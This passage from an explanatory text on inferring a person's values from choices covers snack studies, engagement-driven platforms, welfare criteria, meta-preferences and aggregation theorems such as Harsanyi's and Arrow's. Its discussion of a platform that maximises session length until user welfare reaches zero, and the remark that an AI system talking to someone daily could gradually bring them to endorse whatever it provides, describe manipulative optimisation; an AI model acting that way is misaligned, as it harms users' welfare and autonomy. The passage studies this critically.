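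The difference was clearer when the researchers used the learned rewards to design treatments. The simulated expert preferred the two-reward model's treatments to the clinicians' treatments 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward model and 75.1% for the best possible policy.

Hüyük and colleagues also analysed US liver transplants, using 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and about 2.45 million comparisons. Each comparison paired the patient who received an organ with another who could have received it. They measured need by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how much longer the patient would live with one. In the single-reward model, each day of difference in need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. In the ordered model, need came first, and almost no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than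 65 days.

This matches the US system, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and then lets clinicians decline an organ and wait for a better match. But the priorities come from many decision-makers. The same pattern could come from one person who ranks need above benefit or, as here, from different people who apply the two criteria at different stages.

### Checking the fit

A mixture with more components nearly always fits the recorded choices better, so the learner needs to test it on choices it hasn't used. It should set aside whole evenings, because answers from the same evening share a mood, and seeing some of them would make the rest easier to predict. Choices from new menus are especially informative. For the person who switches between comfort and health, a single fitted Bradley-Terry utility predicts pairwise choices to within about three percentage points. Its standard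 extension to longer menus predicts that they will pick the walk about a third of the time when the sofa, the walk and the gym are all available, whereas the switching model predicts that they will never pick it.

Some sets of choices rule out every mixture of a given kind. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies options that a seller can highlight, for example with a "best-seller" label. Its model assumes that highlighting a product raises only that product's utility. In one example, people choose product *a* 70% of the time when nothing is highlighted, 45% when only *b* or only *c* is highlighted, and 10% when both are. Highlighting *b* or *c* alone lowers *a*'s share by 25 percentage points, so under the model, highlighting both can lower it by at most 50, to 20%. The observed share is 10%, so no mixture of this kind can explain the choices, however many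 components it has.

The learner can also test its method on artificial choices. Stanley and colleagues simulated choosers with known motives and confirmed that their procedure recovered those motives. A similar test with two artificial moods would show whether the planned number of evenings is enough to estimate comfort and health separately. The test should also include a chooser with one noisy utility, to check whether the method wrongly infers a second one.

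If comfort and health are real components of the person's choices, they should remain recognisable when the learner adds a third. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few aims are usually enough in a lexicographic model, because later aims matter only when all the earlier ones are close to tied. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of additional components more directly. It divides a population into groups that weight the same values differently, and computes two scores. Representativeness is the average share of each person's preferences that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. For one person, moods would take the place of groups. If a third mood hardly raises representativeness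 and agrees with an existing one on 98% of comparisons, the learner has probably split one mood in two.

Good predictions still don't show that a component is one of the person's aims. For each fitted utility, the learner can show the person a list of the choices that would maximise it alone, and ask what someone choosing this way would be trying to achieve. If the person describes one list as "taking it easy" and the other as "looking after myself", the learner can ask them to make new choices with only one of these aims in mind, and check whether the matching utility predicts the answers. People may find a meaning in almost any list, so the learner should include a list from a randomly generated utility function. If the person finds an aim in that list just as readily, their descriptions of the other lists are not evidence that the learner has found their aims.

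## Deciding which utilities count as the person's values

A learner that has separated comfort from health can infer which aims drive a person's choices, but not whether the person wants them to. Someone can spend most evenings on the sofa and wish they didn't. If the learner plans their week by how often each aim decided what they did in the past, it will plan more evenings on the sofa.

### Snacks chosen in advance and on the spot

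Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how people's choices change between planning and acting. They told 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam that they would return in a week with a free snack, and asked which one each person would want. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. A week later they brought all the snacks and asked what each person wanted now. They didn't mention the earlier choice, and if anyone asked, they pretended to have no record of it.

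The researchers scheduled each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. This produced four groups of 50. The figures in the last column of the table are approximate and are derived from the published rates of switching.

| When choosing in advance | A week later | Unhealthy snack, in advance | Unhealthy snack, on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
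| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

About 70 of the 99 people who first chose fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the 101 who first chose an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Carelessness would have produced many switches in both directions.

Part of the pattern comes from poor prediction. People who were hungry when they chose in advance picked more unhealthy snacks, although that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived. But people who had just eaten on both occasions knew how they would feel, and their unhealthy choices still rose from 26% in advance to 70% when the snack arrived. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who sincerely promise to quit after one last cigarette.

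They explain this by saying that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, chocolate is worth 100 when eaten and 100 later, and anything in the future counts for half. If the person chooses at the moment of eating, fruit scores 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate scores 100 + 50 = 150. If they choose a week ahead, everything is in the future, so fruit scores 12.5 + 100 = 112.5 and chocolate scores 50 + 50 = 100. The person therefore plans to eat fruit but takes the chocolate when the time comes.

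A modeller can describe this person with two utility functions, one for planning ahead and one for choosing in the moment, and infer both from their choices. But someone stocking the office kitchen still needs to know which one to follow.

### A platform that follows the impulsive system

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what happens when an online platform infers its users' wishes from their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest who emptied it hoped someone would take the bowl away.

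In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and sees posts or videos one at a time.

1. With probability p, the current item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking.
2. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.
3. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
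4. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring system 2 nothing and cost W each. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

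System 2 also decides whether to open the platform, and stays away if it expects negative welfare. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish (higher p), with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that takes long sessions as a sign of happy users will keep raising p, and sessions will get longer until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves users with zero welfare. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy but has the wrong theory of what their behaviour means.

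The platform can't detect its mistake from session length alone. If it improved the content so that q rose to 0.875, with p at zero, sessions would last 8 items and welfare would be 8. Raising p to 0.75 instead would also produce sessions of 8 items, but welfare would be 2.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because system 2 may enjoy it too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. It is still zero for the longest sessions.

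All of these results count only system 2's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. If system 1's enjoyment of each extra item also counted, and was worth 1, it would exactly offset the value of the user's time, and the longer sessions would do no harm. The model explains how a platform can serve one system at the expense of the other, but which one it ought to serve is an assumption.

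### What it costs to steer the platform

A user who knows their own weakness might try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement and updates its estimate of the user after every response.

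One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the person listening for longer, so the algorithm recommends them over calm music. To change that, the person has to reject the singer's songs often enough. If the singer's songs lead to 10 minutes of listening and calm music to 5, the person must accept the singer's songs less than half the time.

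Every refusal gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. When enough other users prefer the tempting content to make it the algorithm's default, refusing pays only for people whose planning horizon, measured in interactions, is longer than

reward of the better content / (reward of the better content − reward of the tempting content)

The horizon must exceed 5 interactions when the rewards are 10 and 8, and 20 when they are 10 and 9.5. Someone with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending it.

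Shirali also proves that adding a small, deliberate inconvenience can help, such as an extra click to signal disinterest. If the click reduces the person's reward by 1 unit in the example with rewards of 10 and 8, the necessary horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The person can now send the message by clicking, so they don't have to refuse the singer as often.

These results assume that users know their own rewards and have a fully rational system 2, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The music example also raises a difficulty for always treating system 2's preferences as the person's values. When the same person relaxes in the evening, the singer's songs may be exactly what they want, so whether the songs are a temptation depends on what the person set out to do.

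### The case for the reflective self

One of the 70 people who chose fruit in advance and then took an unhealthy snack might have chosen an apple and then taken a chocolate bar. The table lists four views about which preferences have authority, and what each implies for this person if the snacks have the values in the earlier example.

| Preferences that count | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The reflective self's | The apple is better, by 225 to 200 |
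| Those that none of the person's choices contradict | Neither snack is better |
| All those inferred from the choices | The apple is somewhere between 25 better and 25 worse |
| Those the person wants to be moved by | It depends on how the person regards the two motives |

Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective self, as do many economists who study impatience. This view is attractive because someone planning ahead sees the pleasure of the chocolate and its later costs from the same distance, so neither gets extra weight merely for being close. Removing that extra weight gives the totals of 225 and 200 in the table. People also side with their own reflective selves when they restrict their later choices. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that users who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

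But the planner can choose the apple without having to give up the chocolate, as if ordering for somebody else. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that their participants demanded self-control from their future selves that they would not demand from their present ones. A defender of the impulsive self can add that people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them, and intellectualise it from a distance.

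The snack data also cast doubt on how reflective the planner is. Among people who were going to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% of those who were hungry while planning chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. The designer of a learner that gives authority to the advance choice must still decide whether to collect that choice before or after lunch.

### Counting only the choices that never conflict

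In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) call x unambiguously chosen over y if a person never chooses y when x is available. They call x better for the person only in that case. When the person's choices conflict, they don't favour some choices over others, and they accept that neither option can be called better.

To apply the rule, an analyst first has to separate the features of an option from the conditions under which the person chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest doing this by imagining that someone else chooses. A red car would still be red, so colour is a feature. But "chosen by me, on the day" would no longer be true, so they call the time of choice an ancillary condition. If the person chooses differently when an ancillary condition changes, the two choices conflict.

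In the snack experiment, hunger at the time of eating changes what a snack is worth, so it belongs in the description of the option. Hunger at the time of choosing, a week earlier, affects which snack the person picks but not what that snack is worth.

One argument for the criterion is that its rankings can't form a cycle. If a person unambiguously chose the sofa over the walk, the walk over the gym and the gym over the sofa, they would have nothing to choose when all three were available. Another is that the criterion never ranks an option the person would choose from a menu below something else on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs.

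The criterion can't rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict, which is when people most want advice. Suppose all the fruit counts as one option and all the unhealthy snacks as another. About 96 of the 200 participants chose an unhealthy snack both times, and 29 chose fruit both times, so the criterion ranks the options for these 125 people but not for the other 75, whose choices conflicted. Noise creates more conflicts. In the Bradley-Terry model, every option has some chance of being chosen, so over a long enough record every pair of options would become ambiguous.

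Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard some choices, such as those the person made while confused. This leaves fewer cases where the choices don't settle which option is better, but the analyst then needs a reason to discard one choice and keep another. Bernheim and Rangel argue that when a person plans one thing and does another, the analyst can't find this reason in the choices alone.

For the person whose mood switches between comfort and health, the result depends on how the learner classifies mood. If mood is an ancillary condition, the criterion ranks options the same way as unanimity between comfort and health, which leaves the sofa, the walk and the gym unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this equivalence holds whenever each condition activates its own utility function and can occur with any menu.

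But Bernheim and Rangel also allow an option's value to depend partly on internal states such as moods. A sofa evening in a comfort mood and a sofa evening in a health mood would then be different options. The person's choices wouldn't conflict, and the best plan would be to give the person what they want in each mood. The learner therefore has to find out whether a comfort mood makes the sofa more enjoyable or only makes it look more appealing beforehand.

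### Whether there is a rational agent inside

The economist Robert Sugden, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), argues that most attempts to correct people's choices assume a fictional inner rational agent, which has consistent preferences but is trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it does. Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) explains Sugden's criticism and replies to part of it.

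Sugden's objection is partly psychological. In a cafeteria, people tend to take whatever is at eye level because a snack's position draws their attention to some of its features and away from others. Attention also explains what people take when the snacks are in a different order. Neither explanation requires a hidden ranking of snacks that the person is failing to act on.

Sugden also denies that perfect reasoning would produce such a ranking. Suppose a person who wants snacks to be healthy, tasty and cheap must choose between one that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one that is cheap and healthy but bland. They may have no precise view of how much each quality matters, so however carefully they reasoned, they could still end up choosing by position.

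This is awkward for anyone who gives authority to a fully rational system 2. Thoma agrees with Sugden that economists shouldn't assume people have one complete, hidden ranking. Either the ranking is supposed to exist in the person's mind, which is psychologically implausible, or it is what the person would want under ideal conditions, which may have little to do with what they want now. For example, a perfectly informed person might have no desire to read, but that isn't a reason against giving books to people who aren't perfectly informed.

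Sugden makes the same charge against Bernheim and Rangel, but here Thoma disagrees. On Thoma's account, a person's interests consist of more basic desires about the features of options, such as taste, health and cost. People combine these desires at the moment of choice, and there may be several acceptable ways of doing so. If a person chooses x over y in every context, this is good evidence that x serves their desires better however they combine them. If the choice changes with the context, their desires may not determine which option is better. This account explains why steady choices count for more without assuming an inner agent.

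Thoma's reply fits a mixture model well because the desires about features are much like primitive utilities. However, it changes the reason for respecting choices. In their original paper, Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. Thoma draws on Bernheim's later interpretation, in which choices matter as evidence of what the person ultimately wants.

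That interpretation allows an outsider to correct some mistakes. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth keeps passing over the mince pies because they don't know the filling is fruit. Their choice reflects a false belief about the pies, so an outsider can disregard that choice without questioning any of their desires. Thoma accepts this kind of correction only on clear evidence, and concedes that it is still paternalistic.

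### Counting every inferred preference

Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, model a person as holding several conflicting preferences at once. Every choice is a compromise among them, much as an election is a compromise among voters. The analyst works out which sets of preferences could have produced the observed choices, and uses them to bound how much better or worse off a change would make the person.

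The scores for comfort and health show roughly how such limits work. Moving from the sofa to the walk loses 3 points of comfort and gains 7 points of health, so the effect on the person lies between −3 and +7. Moving from the walk in the rain to the ordinary walk gains 2 points on both, so it is certainly an improvement. If several sets of preferences could explain the choices, the limits have to cover all of them, so they get wider.

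Green and Hojman's approach can protect an aim that is usually outweighed. Suppose a person cares about their health but chooses the comfort of the sofa every evening. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the sofa is better for them because they always choose it. Green and Hojman's approach allows that this choice may still be worse for them by the standard of one of their own aims.

Bernheim and Rangel see this as a defect. Suppose someone always chooses the walk over the sofa or the gym, and the sofa over the gym. A single ranking explains these choices, but so does a vote that gives two-thirds of the weight to that ranking and one-third to its exact reverse. If the reversed ranking counts, an analyst can't conclude that the walk is better for this person than the gym. An analyst using standard economics would draw that conclusion, and nothing in the person's behaviour suggests that the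 opposing preference exists.

*Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) later made the problem more serious. Green and Hojman study rules for combining preferences in which moving the chosen option up in one ranking never stops it from being chosen. They prove that almost every such rule can produce any pattern of choices, given suitable preferences. Limiting the number of preferences helps, as it does in Ambrus and Rozen's models. With two preferences and three options, the model can explain a taste for compromises but not a cycle.

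Choosing between conflicting preferences matters more for some people than for others. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, measure the distance between two rankings as the probability that their top options differ on a random menu. Comfort ranks the sofa first, then the walk, then the gym, and health ranks them in reverse. Their top options differ on every menu with more than one option, so the distance is 1. If the second ranking were walk, sofa, gym, the top options would differ on only two of the four such menus, and the distance would be 0.5 with all four equally likely. When the distance is small, a learner can usually give good advice without deciding which ranking counts as the person's values.

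### Several verdicts from the same choices

Even an analyst who is sure that a person has one true ranking may be unable to find it. In one example, a person deciding how to spend the evening chooses a walk over the gym, the gym over the sofa, the sofa over a walk, and a walk when all three are available. Akgün and Gerasimou listed every explanation of these choices under several models.

Two of the models assume that the person has a single ranking and imperfect attention, and differ only in how attention works. In one, removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. In the other, if the person notices an option on a long menu, they also notice it on any shorter menu that includes it. Both assumptions sound reasonable. The table shows how many explanations support each ranking.

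| Ranking, best first | Removing unnoticed options changes nothing | Options noticed on long menus stay noticed on shorter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, gym, sofa | 6 | 0 |
| Walk, sofa, gym | 3 | 0 |
| Sofa, walk, gym | 2 | 3 |
| Gym, sofa, walk | 0 | 2 |
| Sofa, gym, walk | 0 | 1 |
| Gym, walk, sofa | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six possible rankings fit the same four choices, and each of the three evenings comes first in at least one of those rankings. So an adviser could recommend the walk, the sofa or the gym and claim to be following the person's true preferences.

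Akgün and Gerasimou narrow the list of explanations by preferring those in which the person notices as much as possible. This cuts the list from 11 to 3 under one model and from 6 to 3 under the other. But they compare only explanations with the same ranking, so this doesn't rule out any rankings.

The same thing happened with real choices in one of their experiments. Among participants whose choices didn't fit a single ranking but fitted the first attention model perfectly, an average of eight explanations remained even after the narrowing. Treating a few choices as mistakes usually leaves one ranking, which gives clearer advice, but it assumes that those choices don't reflect anything the person wants.

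Bernheim and Rangel's criterion needs no theory of attention. On these evenings, it ranks the walk above the gym and the gym above the sofa, but does not rank the walk against the sofa. Yet in two of the explanations, the gym is the person's favourite, and they chose the walk because they didn't notice the gym. If either explanation is right, the criterion ranks the gym and the walk in the wrong order, unless the analyst knows enough about the person's attention to discard that choice.

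### Preferences about one's own preferences

A learner can also ask the person which of their motives they want to act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt described two addicts who crave and take the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to act on a different desire, while the other is content to act on it. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls such preferences about one's own desires meta-preferences, and uses them in a procedure for combining a person's preferences.

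This view improves on the other three by letting each person decide which utilities count as their values, so different people can decide differently. Suppose two participants both planned to eat an apple and then ate chocolate. One is annoyed at having given in again. The other thinks the plan to eat fruit was partly a pose and is glad to have dropped it. Their choices are identical, so no method that looks only at choices could tell them apart. A learner that always took the reflective self's utility as the person's values would be wrong about the second participant.

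Critics reply that a preference about a preference is only one more preference. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that being higher-order doesn't explain why a desire should have authority over a lower one. If the higher desire needs endorsement from a still higher one, the justification never ends. If it doesn't, then a lower desire, such as a desire for chocolate, might not need endorsement either.

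People may also not have settled answers about what they value. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences exist in several layers, from momentary urges to goals, identity and abstract values, and that every layer changes over time. Being asked about a preference can change it. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the facts are the same. An AI system that talks to a person every day could gradually bring them to endorse whatever it already provides. Kanwal and Tran therefore want a person's values to develop in ways that the person endorses on reflection, but they also want limits on manipulation, since manipulation could produce that endorsement.

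These problems make endorsement a fallible test, but a learner can reduce them. It can ask the same question when the person is in different moods, since an answer that stays the same is better evidence than one that changes. It can ask about a motive in general ("do you want comfort to decide how you spend your evenings?") rather than about tonight, when one of the motives is already influencing the person. It can also word the question neutrally and have someone with no stake in the answer ask it.

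The learner can also look at what people do to restrain themselves. Someone who leaves their phone in another room, or clicks a button to see fewer videos, has accepted a small inconvenience to act on what they say they want. This evidence is limited too, because the wish to hide the phone may have no more authority than the later wish to find it. The evidence is more persuasive if the person, asked while looking for the phone, still says they are glad they hid it.

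Many people will endorse both of their aims. For example, a person may be happy to care about both comfort and health, and complain only that comfort takes priority too often. This complaint is about the weights, so it gives the learner no reason to discard either utility function.

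## Combining the utilities into one decision

Someone who values both comfort and health has to decide how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. The usual method is a weighted sum, but comfort and health have no common unit. The sofa scores 10 for comfort and the gym scores 10 for health, but that doesn't make them equally good, because the scores depend on the units chosen.

### Putting comfort and health on one scale

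The simplest remedy is to rescale the utility for each aim so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose a storm has ruled out the walk, leaving the sofa and the gym, and the person gives comfort a weight of 0.45 and health 0.55. After rescaling, the sofa scores 1 for comfort and 0 for health, while the gym scores 0 for comfort and 1 for health. The gym therefore has the higher weighted total, 0.55 to the sofa's 0.45.

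A friend then invites the person to an all-night party, which scores 5 for comfort and −10 for health. The party is worse than the sofa on both aims, so the person will turn it down. But it doubles the range of the health scores, from 10 points to 20.

| Option | Comfort, rescaled | Health, rescaled without the party | Total | Health, rescaled with the party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
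| Gym | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Party | 0.5 | – | – | 0 | 0.225 |

The sofa now beats the gym by 0.725 to 0.55. Adding an invitation that the person was always going to decline has changed their choice between the other two options, which violates property alpha. The weights have not changed, but a point of health now adds 0.0275 to the total instead of 0.055, while a point of comfort still adds 0.045.

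Other ways of rescaling have the same fault if they depend on the list of options. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, a reader showed that under an early version of Armstrong's method, adding trivial copies of options reversed the ranking of two others. The reader concluded that the options need to be about equally fine-grained everywhere.

It is safer to fix the two ends of each scale once and keep them whatever the options are. The weights are then meaningful only for those ends. If the modeller widens the health scale to run from −10 to 10, the weights must change to about 0.29 for comfort and 0.71 for health to keep the same exchange rate. The gym still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.645.

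A fixed exchange rate can also go wrong when the options change greatly. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives an example from population ethics. A weighting of total against average wellbeing might seem sensible for the present population, but if the population became much larger, the average would soon stop affecting the result. A rate that someone sets by thinking about ordinary evenings may be just as poor a guide to a choice that risks years of illness.

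### Asking about trade-offs

One way to set the weights is to ask the person how important each aim is. For *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) asked 50 people to rate the importance of five criteria for a self-driving car, including speed and the risk of a collision. The average weights all fell between 0.18 and 0.22. Averages can hide strong individual views, but the question is also too vague to give a usable weight. Almost everyone thinks health matters more than comfort, yet few people would sit on a hard chair all evening for a tiny gain in health.

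A trade-off question specifies how much the person would gain on one utility and lose on another. For example, the learner might ask whether the person would accept an evening that is 6 points less comfortable but 5 points healthier. At the rates above, the loss is 6 × 0.045 = 0.27 and the gain is 5 × 0.055 = 0.275, so they would just about accept. The learner can vary the amounts until the person has no preference. People don't think in points, so a real question would have to describe the evenings, perhaps as half an hour of brisk exercise against an hour on the sofa.

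The learner can also find the weights by offering gambles. The person chooses between the sofa for certain and a gamble that gives a perfect evening with probability p and a dismal one otherwise. The perfect evening scores 10 on both aims, and the dismal one scores 0 on both. On the 0-to-1 scales, the sofa's total equals the weight on comfort and the gamble's expected total equals p. If the person has no preference when p is 45%, the weight on comfort is 0.45, whether or not a party is one of the available options.

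People tend to favour anything certain, however, as they do when they take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, and this would push up the weight on comfort. Comparing two gambles reduces the problem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how such a comparison can reveal strength of preference. If a is better than b by exactly as much as c is better than d, then

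u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d)

and moving the terms around gives

½u(a) + ½u(d) = ½u(b) + ½u(c)

The person should therefore be indifferent between a coin toss that yields a or d and one that yields b or c. The learner can use such choices to find equal steps in comfort and health without offering a guaranteed outcome.

The person may have no exact break-even point. Thoma (2026) warns that a precise model may attribute a definite attitude to someone who doesn't have one. Asking for upper and lower limits is often enough. If the person would definitely keep the sofa when p is 40% and definitely take the gamble when p is 50%, the weight on comfort is between 0.4 and 0.5, and the gym beats the sofa throughout that range.

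### The argument for a weighted sum

Trade-off questions can supply weights, but they don't show that adding is the right way to combine the aims. The main argument for adding is a theorem about the members of a society, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the theorem also covers the competing interests of one individual.

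The theorem has two premises. One is that the preferences under each aim, and the person's overall preferences, all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so that each ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The other is that if two prospects are equally good under every aim, they are equally good overall. It follows that

overall utility = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

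with the same weights for every option. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Take two gambles with the same average comfort and the same average health. They are equally good under each aim, so they must be equally good overall. Overall utility therefore depends only on the two averages.
2. A coin toss between the sofa and the gym averages 5 on both aims. Its overall utility is halfway between those of the sofa and the gym, because the person's overall preferences follow expected utility. A certain evening that scores 5 on both aims has the same averages, so it must have this halfway utility too.
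3. The same argument works for any pair of options and any odds. The only formulas that always behave this way are weighted sums, with or without an added constant.

The theorem does not determine the weights, which may even be negative. Pitis chose the weak premise about indifference to allow for an aim that ought to count against an option, such as a sociopath's in a society. Guaranteeing positive weights requires the stronger premise that an option is better overall if it is better under one aim and no worse under any other. The scores must also be the utilities that describe the person's choices among gambles on each aim. Questionnaire ratings of comfort out of ten may not describe those choices.

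Each premise is open to doubt. A person who finds the sofa and the gym incomparable doesn't have complete preferences, and the 17 students in May's experiment who chose in a cycle didn't have transitive ones.

Under the independence premise, mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which the person prefers. People with a minimum standard for one aim can break this rule. Suppose someone wants as much comfort as possible, provided that health averages at least 4. They prefer the walk to the sofa, because the sofa's health score is 0. An equal chance of the walk or the gym averages 3.5 for comfort and 8.5 for health, while an equal chance of the sofa or the gym averages 5 for both. Both mixtures meet the standard, so the person now prefers the one with the sofa, which is more comfortable.

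The same person violates the premise of continuity, which says that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. This person ranks the walk above the gym and the gym above the sofa. A gamble between the walk and the sofa is worse than the gym if the chance of the walk is below 57%, because average health is then below 4. Once the chance reaches 57%, the gamble meets the standard and is much better than the gym because it offers far more comfort, so no gamble between the walk and the sofa is exactly as good as the gym.

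Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints fall outside the standard theory. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the person doesn't really think a health average of 3.99 is hopeless and 4 is fine. The sharp limit, they would say, is a convenient rule of thumb for someone whose concern about health grows steadily. This reply seems right about evenings at home, but less so about a limit such as a lethal dose.

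The second premise is also open to question. A coin toss between the sofa and the gym averages 5 for comfort and 5 for health, and so does a coin toss between the perfect evening and the dismal one. The premise therefore requires the person to be indifferent between the two tosses. But someone might well choose the first, because it guarantees that the evening will be good in at least one way. This person's preferences can still satisfy every condition of expected utility theory, and they fit Keeney's multiplicative form, in which the product of the scores also counts.

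Pitis also mentions the assumption that all the preferences use the same probabilities. This is a serious problem for groups, whose members disagree about the facts, but less so for a single person, who usually has one set of beliefs about, for example, how sore they will be after the gym.

### Arrow's theorem inside one person

A weighted sum requires knowing how much better one option is than another. Often a learner has only the order, such as that the sofa is more comfortable than the walk and the walk is healthier. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, is about combining the rankings of several voters, and it applies in the same way to the rankings that one person's aims produce.

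Suppose there are at least three options and at least two aims. A rule takes the ranking under each aim, whatever those rankings are, and returns a complete overall ranking without cycles. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If x ranks above y under every aim, x ranks above y overall.
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how x and y compare under each aim, and not on any other option.
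- No single aim determines the overall order of every pair it ranks.

A sofa, a walk and a cold swim illustrate the main step of the proof for two aims. From most to least comfortable, they are sofa, walk, swim, and from most to least healthy, they are walk, swim, sofa. Suppose the rule ranks the sofa above the walk. The walk is better than the swim on both aims, so it ranks above the swim, and therefore so does the sofa. But the sofa is better than the swim only on comfort. By the second condition, the sofa must then rank above the swim whenever it is more comfortable and the swim is healthier. Repeating the argument with other options extends this to every pair, so comfort alone decides the ranking. If the rule ranks the walk above the sofa, the same reasoning shows that health alone decides. If it ranks the sofa and the walk equally, the sofa must still rank above the swim, so comfort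 decides again.

Each familiar method violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. A majority vote among three criteria can produce a cycle like May's. The Borda ranking of two options can depend on which other options are present. A lexicographic order follows the first aim on every pair that aim ranks, whatever the other aims favor. Requiring unanimity among the aims leaves some pairs of options unranked.

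A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate meets all three conditions and never produces a cycle. It uses more information than rankings, so it is not a counterexample. Eckersley makes the related point that Arrow's theorem rules out comparing preferences, a restriction that may not apply to AI systems.

The learner has to be able to compare strengths across aims as well as within each one. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if the rule can use the gaps between scores under each aim but cannot compare a gap in comfort with a gap in health. Rescaling by the range makes that comparison possible, but the comparison then depends on which options are available, which is why the party affected the choice between the sofa and the gym.

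Comparing the strengths of preferences is easier within one person than between two. The same person feels the comfort of the sofa and the benefits of the gym, and can say which difference matters more to them, whereas nobody experiences both Alice's comfort and Bob's. Someone who can't answer trade-off questions at all doesn't have this advantage.

### Protecting the aim that does worst

A weighted sum allows a large gain on one aim to make up for any loss on another. The maximin rule prevents this by judging each option by its lowest score. The walk wins because its lowest score is 7, while the sofa and the gym each have a low of 0. But maximin also ranks a dreary evening that scores 1 on both aims above the gym, which scores 10 for health and 0 on the other aim.

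Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested softer versions. They had in mind conflicts between the values of one person as well as conflicts between people. Their most successful rule transforms each score x and then adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

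Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra point counts for less as a score rises above zero, and each lost point counts for more as a score falls below zero. The sofa and the gym each get ln(11), or 2.4, and the walk gets 2 × ln(8), or 4.2. Even a poor walk that scores 4 on both aims gets 3.2, which is higher than both the sofa and the gym. No weighted sum of the original scores could rank that walk above both.

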